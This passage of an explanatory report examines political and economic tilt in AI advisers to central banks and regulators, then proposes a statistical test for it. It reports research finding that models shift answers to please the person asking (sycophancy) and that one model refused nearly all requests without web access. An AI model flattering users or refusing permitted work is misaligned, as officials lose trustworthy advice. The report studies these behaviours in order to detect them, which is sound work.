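Some US agencies have given AI a much more explicit direction. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up to cut spending and regulation, presented a tool called SweetREX to the federal housing department in the summer of 2025. The tool reads each section of the department's regulations, assesses whether a statute requires it, and recommends keeping, deleting or partly deleting it. Staff and lawyers then review the recommendations in a spreadsheet, and the tool drafts the documents needed to repeal the rules.

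The instructions in the *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which the group Democracy Forward obtained through a public records request, say that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". They list nine grounds for objecting to a regulation, including that it lacks a clear basis in law, burdens small businesses or impedes innovation. Only one mentions public benefits, and it concerns rules whose costs appear to outweigh those benefits. Employees have to write about three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool would delete, but only one to justify deleting a section that it would keep.

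Even a model with balanced views would recommend many deletions under these instructions, so its output is no evidence of the model's own tilt, just as the votes of a simulated hawk are not. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a person familiar with the documents who worried that language models tend to adopt whatever outcome their users prefer. The same person said it was unclear from the documents whether the department had written or repealed any rule because of the tool. The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations* describes a July 2025 presentation on DOGE's wider plans, which proposed analyzing about 200,000 federal regulations and removing half of them.

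Virginia gave its tool a narrower task. According to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025), the tool would scan all the state's regulations and guidance for conflicts with statutes, redundancies and wording that agencies could streamline. A lawyer can check whether a rule conflicts with a statute, so that question leaves less to a model's judgment than whether a rule impedes innovation. The order still asks the tool to look only for problems in existing rules, not for risks that those rules fail to cover.

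The US Department of Transportation wants AI to write rules as well as cut them. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee recalled that the draft produced in his demonstration seemed to lack the regulation's actual text.

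A model's own bias has more room to affect regulation when the model drafts rules than when it deletes them under fixed instructions. An official who asks Gemini to draft a rule without specifying the thresholds, exemptions and deadlines leaves those choices to the model. A small bias towards more or less regulation could then recur across many rules without anyone having decided on it.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a bias toward more or less regulation in rules drafted with AI. *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog summary of work by the legal scholar Bridget Dooling, notes that American agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that readers may not recognize the text it produces. People who want to challenge a rule in court over an agency's use of AI therefore can't tell which rules to challenge.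 Researchers also can't compare the strictness of AI-drafted and human-written rules until agencies say which are which.

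## How wording, role and sources change the answer

A bias found in an experiment may come from the model or from how the experimenter questioned it. A paragraph about the president's wishes was enough to sway Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee, and Gürdal and Torul's models avoided the strongest survey label whatever the proposition. A central bank needs to know the source of the bias, because rewording a question is much easier than changing the model.

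### Dividing a pot of money

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how firmly models hold an economic preference. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City first published the study in November 2025. It covers ten models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama 4.

In the dictator game, player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps the whole pot, so a player who cares only about money offers nothing. In a variant called the pie game, A divides the pot in two and B chooses which part to take, so even a selfish A should divide it equally. Gemma 3 divided the pot about equally in the pie game and offered nothing in the dictator game, which suggests that it could distinguish between the two games' incentives. Most of the other models shared generously in both.

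The size of the pot made no practical difference to the offers, but the model's role often did. The table gives estimated offers in the dictator game when the researchers didn't ask the model for reasons.

| Model | Advising player A | Playing A, third-person prompt | Playing A, first-person prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
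| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Llama 4 Scout gave away almost half the pot when it played A, but advised a human A to keep nearly everything. The two responses may be consistent, since an adviser can reasonably protect a client's money and leave generosity to the client. But Chupilkin's results may not apply to AI advisers, because his models played governors and ministers, while a central bank would use a model to advise one.

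### How strongly models dislike unequal shares

To measure the dislike of unequal shares, Cook and colleagues used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If A offers a share $p$, the value of the outcome to A is

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The first term is the share A keeps. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much A minds having more than B, and $\beta$ measures how much A minds having less. Economists usually swap the two letters, as in *LLM economicus?* (2024), where $\alpha$ stands for envy and $\beta$ for guilt.

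Keeping everything is worth $1 - \alpha$ and an equal split is worth 0.5, so the equal split is better once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. Phi 4's estimated $\alpha$ is about 1.48. At that weight, keeping everything is worth −0.48, offering a quarter is worth 0.01 and offering half is worth 0.50. Cook and colleagues cite an average human estimate of 0.42, which gives values of 0.58, 0.54 and 0.50, so a person with that weight slightly prefers to keep everything.

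Eight of the nine models with usable estimates had an $\alpha$ between about 1.5 and 3.7, and the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, had 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered nothing. A survey of earlier experiments put the two weights for humans at 0.42 and 0.49. If that survey used the letters in the usual way, the right human comparison for $\alpha$ is 0.49, which is still far below the eight models.

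Some of this apparent fairness seems to come from a misunderstanding of the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game a refusal costs A nothing. The formula doesn't account for mistaken beliefs about the rules, so it treats the mistake as a dislike of inequality. Judging Omar by his interest rate alone would similarly mistake his forecast for a preference.

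The formula also comes with an estimate of randomness, which Cook and colleagues describe as small. By their figures, though, Phi 4 would offer exactly half only about four times in ten.

Models treat equality differently from task to task. The models in *Outraged AI* (2025) punished unfair splits more often than people did, even when the split was 16 to 14. In one problem from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, people chose the equal division in 32.6% of answers and GPT-4o chose it once in 100. The models in that study prioritized the total benefit over equal shares. GPT-4o mini's 14-point deduction for inequality when it played a central banker may therefore not predict what it would do in a different task.

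### Reframing, personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues then tried three ways of changing the offers, starting with disguising the game. In one version, a currency trader may offer an institutional buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Other models' offers also moved towards zero as the prompts became more anonymous and less like sharing.

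The disguise probably worked in part because the models no longer recognized a famous experiment. But it also made the choice morally different, because someone who would split a windfall with a stranger has no reason to give a financial institution a discount. A change in the offer therefore doesn't prove that the original generosity was shallow.

Personas had much less effect. The researchers described 60 invented Americans to seven models and collected roughly 25,000 answers from each. Persona explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in any other model's. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant called Kathleen, it still offered 45% but justified the offer in an accountant's language. The profiles in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee had larger effects, perhaps because they stated each member's views on interest rates instead of leaving the model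 to infer them from a job and a hometown.

The last method, a control vector, leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the model's internal activity. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" in one and "a fair and equitable agent" in the other. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other gives a vector, $\Delta$, that points from fairness towards self-interest. They then added a multiple of it while the model worked on its answer:

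$$g'_k = f_k(g_{k-1} + s\Delta)$$

Here $g_{k-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $f_k$ is the calculation in layer $k$, and $s$ sets the strength. Positive values of $s$ moved offers towards zero and negative values moved them towards half. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 made fairly equal offers. The vector the researchers built from the currency version of the game also worked on the original, so it seems to capture something more general than one prompt's wording. A central bank can use the method only on a model whose internal workings it can access, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

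### Waiting for a better job

Interest rate decisions involve time as well as fairness, because a rate rise reduces employment before most of its benefits arrive. Cook and colleagues measured patience with a job search problem. Each day an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a wage offer, which she can accept permanently or refuse and see a new offer the next day. A patient worker holds out for more, so the lowest wage she accepts reveals her discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. At a discount factor of 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents today.

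The models' average discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8, which is very impatient by human standards. For most models, the estimates also varied by 0.2 to 0.3 around their average as the wages and benefits changed. Presenting the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor by 0.46 and lowered OLMo 2's by 0.52. Personas again made little difference, and a control vector changed Phi 4's discount factor but not Gemma 3's.

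These figures are weak evidence that the models prefer quick rewards, because much of the apparent impatience is probably a failure to solve the job-search problem. The prompt told the models to maximize lifetime income and gave the daily chance of dying, which together determine how patient they should have been. Nearly all of the models sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit, and the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost any offer.

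### More accurate beliefs, more human preferences

Better models would gradually eliminate the problem if such failures were its only cause. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that this was happening for beliefs but not for preferences. The study asked 12 models from 2023 and 2024 six classic psychology questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each.

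One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final outcomes are identical, but most people take the certain gain in the first part and gamble in the second.

| Large model | Mostly human-like answers, out of 6 preference questions | Mostly rational answers, out of 10 belief questions |
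|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older and smaller models gave fewer human-like answers about preferences and fewer rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes the preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve the beliefs. Abdel Haq and colleagues more recently found that GPT-5.4 valued several features of a life much as people do, which fits the pattern for preferences.

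A model with human-like preferences can give different advice on the same policy depending on how staff describe it. If a million jobs are at risk, staff can write that a policy would save half of them or that half would be lost. A model that takes risks to avoid losses may accept the policy under the first description and choose a riskier one under the second.

Bini and colleagues also found that the large models, when shown a random series, judged its persistence about right when forecasting one step ahead but overestimated it at five steps. If inflation is two points above target and 60% of any gap carries over each quarter, the gap will be 0.16 points after five quarters, but a forecaster who thinks 80% carries over will expect 0.66. Under the Taylor rule, that error adds 75 basis points to the recommended rate.

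Telling the models to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. On three questions about gains and losses, a longer instruction with a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. A summary of known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29%. An official who pastes a list of common errors into a prompt could therefore make the advice worse, although nobody knows whether current models react the same way.

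### Agreeing with the person who asks

Models also tend to adapt their answers to the views of the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 500 multiple-choice questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. Starting the prompt with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" lowered that share to 14–43%. The equivalent sentence for a progressive Democrat raised it less, to 85–93%.

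Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume by default that the asker is left-leaning. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In 75% of cases, the models also predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer. On this view, part of the left-wing lean that audits find comes from the models giving the answer they expect the auditor to want.

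However, a model could read the sentence about being a conservative Republican as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, whereas a model committed to its views should have resisted. But if every model simply imitated a Republican, the models that started furthest left would also move the most. The experiment shows that the default answers are easy to change, but it doesn't establish why.

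*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to economic advice, with 450 policy questions on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. One question described stricter air quality standards that raise investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Thirteen models wrote free-form comments of up to 200 words. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Some prompts described the user's political group, while others included a paragraph of the user's opinions without naming a group.

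The table shows how much further right the comments were for a right-wing user than for a left-wing one.

| Model | User's group known | User's opinion known |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 followed the user's group label closely but leaned against the user's stated opinion, so a test that used only opinions would have missed its sycophancy. Slant caused by a label was also harder to see. The share of comments that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28% when the user gave an opinion, but only to 20% when the model knew the user's group. Giving five of the models a political persona changed their starting positions but had almost no effect on how far a user could move them. The scores are approximate, since the judges' ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings in a check of 100 comments.

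Sycophancy thus appears in both forced choices and free text, although the two studies' scales are too different to show which format produces more. Long conversations may increase it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. Neither experiment asked for an interest rate, but an official who argues with a chatbot about a rate decision still has reason to be wary when it starts agreeing with her.

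### Advice that follows from the sources

A model that searches the web can also pick up a bias from what it finds. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) studied this during Japan's general election of February 2026, using 36,300 invented voter profiles that varied in gender, region, urban or rural home, and opinion on one of 12 issues. Five models with web search, including GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, had to recommend one of 11 parties.

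The voter's opinion changed the chance that a model would recommend a given party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by 0.5 to 7. For most left-wing opinions, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though at least one other party held the same position on each of these issues. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 points. The pattern was weaker on some economic questions. Wanting a lower consumption tax raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by no more than 6 points in any model, although the party wanted to cut the tax permanently or abolish it.

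Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models use. The Communist Party publishes its daily newspaper on a free website, and models often classify the paper as independent journalism, while major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' software from reading their sites. Party websites, mostly the Communists', were the main source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers were in 13%.

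Live search appears to be only part of the explanation, based on the researchers' own follow-up tests. In March 2026, they tested four newer models with and without web access. The table shows how many percentage points a left-wing opinion added to the chance of a Communist recommendation.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
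| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused nearly every request when it had no web access. Turning off search substantially weakened the pattern in two of the older models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the others, the association between left-wing opinions and the Communist Party must already have been in the model, perhaps because its training data came from the same open websites. In the cleanest comparison of sources, letting Grok search X as well as the web changed no party's share by more than about 2 points.

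An adviser on interest rates would face a similar imbalance. Central banks publish their statements, speeches and minutes for free, while much of the criticism appears in newspapers and bank research that charge for access. Suppose the central bank forecasts inflation of 2.5% and outside economists forecast 3.5%. A model that reads both and takes the average will use 3%. If it can open only the central bank's website, it will use 2.5%, and the Taylor rule will give a rate 75 basis points lower. Because the model favours whoever publishes for free, it would look dovish in that year and hawkish in a year when the central bank's forecast was higher than the outside economists'.

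The freely available pages on regulation may come from industry groups or campaigners. According to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall expects political parties to start writing for AI models, as they once learned to write for search engines. Lobbyists have the same incentive to write for AI models.

### Preference, default or noise

These experiments support distinguishing between noise, defaults and stable preferences, which can look alike in a single test. Noise is variation with no consistent direction. A default is a consistent lean that an instruction can remove. A stable preference persists wherever the instructions leave the model a choice.

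| What the researcher changes | Noise | Default | Stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and asks again | direction varies | same direction | same direction |
| Wording, but not meaning | direction varies | same direction | same direction |
| The goal, the role or the asker | no pattern | lean disappears or reverses | lean returns wherever there is discretion |

Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between repeated runs but not the effect of arbitrary wording. If a model recommends a rate cut under one wording and a rate rise under an equivalent one, it has no policy tilt, even if it gives the same answer every time a given wording is repeated.

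The left-wing lean that Törnberg and Schimmel measured is a default that the prompt can change. When they repeated the main questions several times, the answers varied by at most about a fifth of the shift that the Republican sentence produced. Llama 4 Scout's generosity is also a default, since it disappeared when the model acted as an adviser. The discount factors in the job search are quite noisy. OLMo 2's equal offers are closer to a stable preference because they persisted when the role and persona changed. A control vector could change them, but that isn't evidence against a stable preference, because it alters the model itself and not just the question.

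A model told to care only about inflation may comply fully, as Ruth would if the law required it, and still lean towards jobs when the mandate allows either choice. Tests for a preference therefore need instructions that permit several answers, such as a dual mandate with no stated value of λ.

Chupilkin's finding that models put unemployment ahead of inflation held across five models and thousands of repeated answers, which is too consistent to be noise. None of his July prompts gave the model a mandate, so it is unknown whether the finding reflects a default that models fall back on without one or a preference they would keep even with one. Both have the same effect on an official who asks a chatbot a plain question, but stating the mandate in the prompt can correct a default, while a stable preference may require a different model.

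## Designing a test for policy tilt

A central bank can test an adviser for policy tilt by describing invented economies to it and comparing the rates it recommends with a benchmark. Nobody has published a test that includes every step in the table. Steps marked "none known" are proposals that nobody has reported trying.

| Step | Closest published precedent |
|---|---|
| Name the benchmark | Gürdal and Torul used panels of economists |
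| Cross inflation with the output gap | Chupilkin crossed seven policy outcomes |
| Ask for a rate | Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee |
| Include mirrored cases | none known for interest rates |
| Give experts the same sheets | Anesti and colleagues, with households |
| Repeat with several wordings | Lee and colleagues, for predictions about policies |
| Supply the forecast, the effects of policy and the weights in stages | none known |
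| Estimate the implied Taylor rule | none known for a language model |
| Test for equivalence | none known for policy advice |

### The benchmark and the data sheets

An invented economy has no later outcome to compare the adviser's recommendation with, so the benchmark has to be the mandate or the choices of experts. A mandate rarely implies an exact rate, so the best benchmark is usually the rate that the bank's own economists choose after reading it. The bank should also decide in advance how large a gap from the benchmark it will tolerate. A reasonable choice is 12.5 basis points, half an ordinary step, because a smaller gap would often disappear when the committee rounds to the nearest 25.

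Each data sheet describes one economy. The 64 sheets combine eight levels of inflation, from 0.25% to 3.75%, with eight output gaps, from −1.75% to +1.75%, both in half-point steps. Every sheet also gives an inflation target of 2%, a natural rate of 2% and a current policy rate of 4%, which is what the Taylor rule recommends when inflation is on target and the output gap is zero. Across the 64 sheets, the rule's recommended rate ranges from 0.5% to 7.5%, so the adviser never has to consider a rate below zero.

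The prompt should ask for a policy rate, not an approval score, because a model that tends to approve proposals might approve both a rise and a cut in the same economy. In Chupilkin's July experiment, GPT-4o mini gave some packages 100 out of 100 but none less than 10, and its average score was above 58 in all five scenarios. If staff normally ask the adviser for reasons, the test prompt should too, because asking for them can change the answer.

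### Mirrored cases

In a mirrored pair, two economies miss their targets by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose inflation is 3.25% and the output gap is +0.75 on one sheet, and inflation is 0.75% and the gap is −0.75 on its mirror. The Taylor rule gives a rise of 225 basis points for the first and a cut of 225 for the second. The 64 sheets form 32 such pairs.

An adviser who raises the rate by 100 basis points on the high-inflation sheet and cuts it by 100 on the other is cautious, but the two changes average zero, so she has no lean towards high or low rates. An adviser who raises by 200 and cuts by 240 has an average of −20, which is a dovish lean. Both would have looked dovish in a test with only high-inflation sheets. Caution is also why Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee looked dovish in 2022 and hawkish in March 2020.

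A lean can arise because the adviser ignores the sheet and uses a lower natural rate, habitually expects too little inflation, or gives more weight to a slump than to an equally large boom. The last cause is plausible for language models, since Chupilkin's revised experiment found that they react more to losses than to gains. Experts may lean too, so the model's average should be compared with theirs, not with zero.

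Mirrored pairs don't detect Ruth, who doubles the weight on the output gap. She would raise the rate by 262.5 basis points on the first sheet and cut it by the same amount on the second, so her average is also zero. She differs most visibly from the standard rule when the two goals conflict. With inflation at 3.25% and a gap of −0.75, the rule calls for a rise of 150 basis points and Ruth for 112.5, so she looks dovish. On the mirror of that sheet, she cuts by less than the rule and looks hawkish. A regression can detect her preference by measuring how strongly she responds to the output gap.

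### The same sheets for experts, in several wordings

The experts need the same information as the model. When Anesti and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with British households, they gave the model average price rises over the three months before the survey, to approximate what the households knew. For the interest rate test, experts and model can read the same sheet. Few economists would fill in all 64 sheets, but 20 experts answering eight mirrored pairs each would provide five answers per sheet.

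The test also needs to vary its wording. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between two defensible courses of action and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. The models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, although their ranking stayed broadly the same. A central bank can therefore use a few wordings to find out which of several models is the most dovish, but it needs more to find out whether a model's tilt exceeds 12.5 basis points.

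Extra test runs are usually more useful for trying new wordings of a question than for repeating the same one. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Žatuchin in which going from one answer per question to 20 raised reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a measure with a maximum of 1. Useful variations include giving the output gap before inflation, addressing the model as the governor or as the governor's adviser, and translating the sheet into the bank's working language.

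The test should use the same temperature that staff will use. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the result. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

### Finding the source of a tilt

If the model's rates differ from the experts', the bank can find out why by supplying the inputs to the decision one at a time. The first set of sheets gives only current data, so the model has to make its own forecast. The second set adds the staff's forecast, the third adds the effect of a rate change on inflation and unemployment, and the fourth adds λ, the weight on unemployment. The experts also answer all four sets. If the gap between their rates and the model's closes when an input is added, that input is the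 source of the tilt.

Omar, Lena and Ruth all advised "hold" in the earlier example, although the starting assumptions implied a rise of 50 basis points. The staged sheets would distinguish between the three.

| Adviser | Own forecast | Forecast supplied | Effects of policy also supplied | Weight also stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, who expects less inflation | hold | up 50 | up 50 | up 50 |
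| Lena, who thinks rate rises cost more jobs | hold | hold | up 50 | up 50 |
| Ruth, who minds unemployment more | hold | hold | hold | up 50 |

On the last set, the loss function gives one correct answer. If a gap remains, the adviser has miscalculated or hasn't followed the instructions. It may also still be using its own forecast instead of the staff's. To check for this, the researcher can change the staff forecast and see whether the recommended rate moves.

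When an adviser's tilt has more than one source, the amount attributed to each depends on which is corrected first. Suppose she combines Omar's forecast with Ruth's weight. By the formula from the earlier example, she cuts the rate by 33 basis points when she should raise it by 50, a gap of 83. Supplying the forecast first moves her recommendation to no change, which accounts for 33 points of the gap, and stating the weight accounts for the remaining 50. In the opposite order, the weight accounts for 33 and the forecast for 50. Averaging the two orders assigns about 42 to each.

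That average is a Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result among its causes. Anesti and colleagues used it to measure how much each item of price information in a prompt influenced GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. To apply it to rate recommendations, the bank has to run the steps in every order, which for three inputs takes eight sets of sheets instead of four.

### The model's implied Taylor rule

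A regression of the recommended rates on inflation and the output gap summarizes the adviser's behavior in three numbers:

$$i = c + \beta_\pi(\pi - 2) + \beta_y y$$

Here $c$ is the rate the adviser would choose with inflation on target and no output gap, $\beta_\pi$ is how much the adviser changes the rate for each extra point of inflation, and $\beta_y$ is how much it changes the rate for each extra point of output. Because the sheets pair every level of inflation with every output gap, the regression can separate the two responses. The table describes several hypothetical advisers.

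| Adviser | $c$ | $\beta_\pi$ | $\beta_y$ | Mirrored average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule | 4.0% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ruth | 4.0% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always expects half a point too little inflation | 3.25% | 1.5 | 0.5 | −75 points |
| Optimist who expects half of each miss | 4.0% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cautious adviser who goes half as far as the rule | 4.0% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The optimist and the cautious adviser follow the same rule, so no regression can distinguish them. A tester can tell them apart with the staged sheets, because the optimist returns to the standard rule when she receives the staff's forecast and the cautious adviser doesn't.

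*Vector Autoregressions with Parsimoniously Time Varying Parameters* (2014) notes that the policy rate should rise by more than inflation does, so a $\beta_\pi$ below 1 is a warning in itself.

Estimates from a central bank's history make a poor benchmark for these numbers. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) includes estimates of 0.20 to 0.28 for the Bank of Canada's response to inflation from 1991 to 2019, far below Taylor's 1.5. Such figures depend on what else the equation contains. If it includes the previous quarter's interest rate, for example, the inflation coefficient measures only the first quarter's response. Experts' answers to the same 64 sheets avoid this problem.

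### How much repeated answers are worth

Language models answer quickly and cheaply, so it is tempting to collect thousands of answers and treat them all as separate evidence. But 20 answers to one sheet are mostly the same answer. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers per sheet and $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same sheet. With 20 answers per sheet and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 19 = 16.2, so 1,280 answers to 64 sheets are equivalent to about 1,280/16.2 = 79 independent answers. Repeating the same 64 sheets without limit would raise that only to 80. Asking 256 sheets five times each also produces 1,280 answers, but these are equivalent to about 305 independent ones.

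The simplest solution is to average the answers to each sheet and treat those averages as the data. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tested whether chatbots refer people to professional help, similarly averaged over reworded prompts within 42 groups of symptoms. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for the actual correlation within each group. Chupilkin used these, treating the 100 answers to each vignette as one cluster.

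Suppose the model's rate is 20 basis points below the experts' on average, and the gaps on the 64 sheets have a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is 40/√64 = 5, and the 95% interval runs from about −30 to −10. The interval excludes zero, so the model has a dovish tilt. It includes −12.5, so the test hasn't shown that the tilt exceeds the bank's tolerance of 12.5 basis points. If the average stayed at −20, about 110 sheets would be enough to show that it does.

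An analyst who treated the 1,280 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of about 1.2 and an interval from −22 to −18. She would wrongly conclude that the test had shown the tilt to be larger than the tolerance.

Even the correct interval applies only to the experts who took part. Suppose economists' average preferred rates across all the sheets have a standard deviation of 30 basis points. The average of 20 experts then has a standard error of 6.7 basis points, and including it widens the interval to between −36 and −4. The bank can reduce this uncertainty by recruiting more experts, but not by adding sheets. The choice of wordings adds uncertainty in the same way, so the bank should report the average gap for each wording as well as the overall figure.

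Sixty-four sheets is not far above the 50 or so clusters that Didenko and colleagues cite as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when questions come in groups. Its examples score answers as right or wrong, and the standard formula is less reliable for those scores than for averages of interest rates, but the intervals are still worth checking. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can do this by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random and recalculating the result. It can also estimate how many test items a comparison needs.

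### Showing that there is no tilt

Failing to find a tilt doesn't show that there is none. If the average gap is −5 and the standard error is 10, the 95% interval runs from −25 to +15, which includes both zero and a tilt twice as large as the tolerance.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of no tilt. The bank starts by assuming that the gap is at least 12.5 basis points in either direction, and tries to reject both possibilities, usually at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −12.5 and +12.5. If the gap is −3 with a standard error of 5, the interval runs from about −11 to +5, and the bank can say that any tilt is within its tolerance. If the gap is −5 instead, the interval runs from about −13 to +3, and the result is inconclusive.

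A small test will often be inconclusive even for a neutral adviser. If the standard deviation is 40, a neutral adviser would pass a 64-sheet test only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 88 sheets. A bank should do this calculation before the test, because a supplier with a neutral model could otherwise fail by chance.

### Memory, updates and the full system

An invented country has no history in the model's training data, which makes it the best setting for measuring how an adviser responds to inflation and output. But it can't show whether the adviser forecasts well. Testing that requires real data from after the training cutoff. If the model can search the web, the bank must turn search off or limit it to documents from before the forecast date. The cutoff also needs checking. Anesti and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with questions about later events to confirm that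 it had no information about them, and repeated the questions until December 2025 in case the supplier had changed the model.

Real figures without dates or country names give realistic combinations of data, but a model may recognize 8% inflation with a near-zero policy rate as the United States in early 2022. After each answer, the researcher can ask the model to guess the country and year, and drop the sheets it identifies. As another check, the researcher can repeat a sheet with a different stated date, as in Eliseev and Seleznev's fake-date test.

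The bank should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. Comparing both versions on the same sheets removes most of the variation between economies. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 16 basis points across 64 sheets, the standard error of the average difference is 2 points, and the bank would usually detect a shift of 6 points. The bank should keep some sheets secret, since a later model could be trained on published ones along with the experts' answers.

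Staff will usually use a product that adds standing instructions, a collection of documents and perhaps web search to the bare model, and any of these can move the recommended rate. The bank should therefore run the sheets on both the complete system and the bare model. If the gap is −5 for the bare model and −20 for the complete system, the bank should look at the instructions and documents before it considers changing suppliers. The bank can also run the sheets with a cover note from an official who wants higher rates, and then with one from an official who wants lower rates. The economy is the same in both cases, so a difference between the two answers shows how far the adviser adapts to the person asking.

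### The same test for regulation

A test on regulation can ask for a limit instead of a rate. Suppose factories may currently have up to 50 units of a harmful dust in the air. Each sheet lists the cost to firms and the number of deaths at every limit from 30 to 70, and values each prevented death at 10 million dollars. The net benefit is highest at a limit of 40 on one sheet and at 60 on its mirror. On each sheet, moving from 50 to the best limit raises the net benefit by 20 million dollars a year.

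An adviser that chooses limits of 45 and 55 is cautious but balanced, because they average 50, the benchmark. One that chooses 36 and 56 averages 46, which is 4 units stricter. Some rules, such as whether pharmacies need a license, have no natural scale. For these, the adviser can score two proposals with the same net benefit, one to introduce the rule and one to repeal it. A higher score for introducing it suggests a lean towards regulation, while low scores for both suggest a preference for leaving things as they are.

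If the adviser has to choose from a list, the test should vary the order of the options. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. Such a model could appear to favor stricter rules only because "tighten" was listed first.

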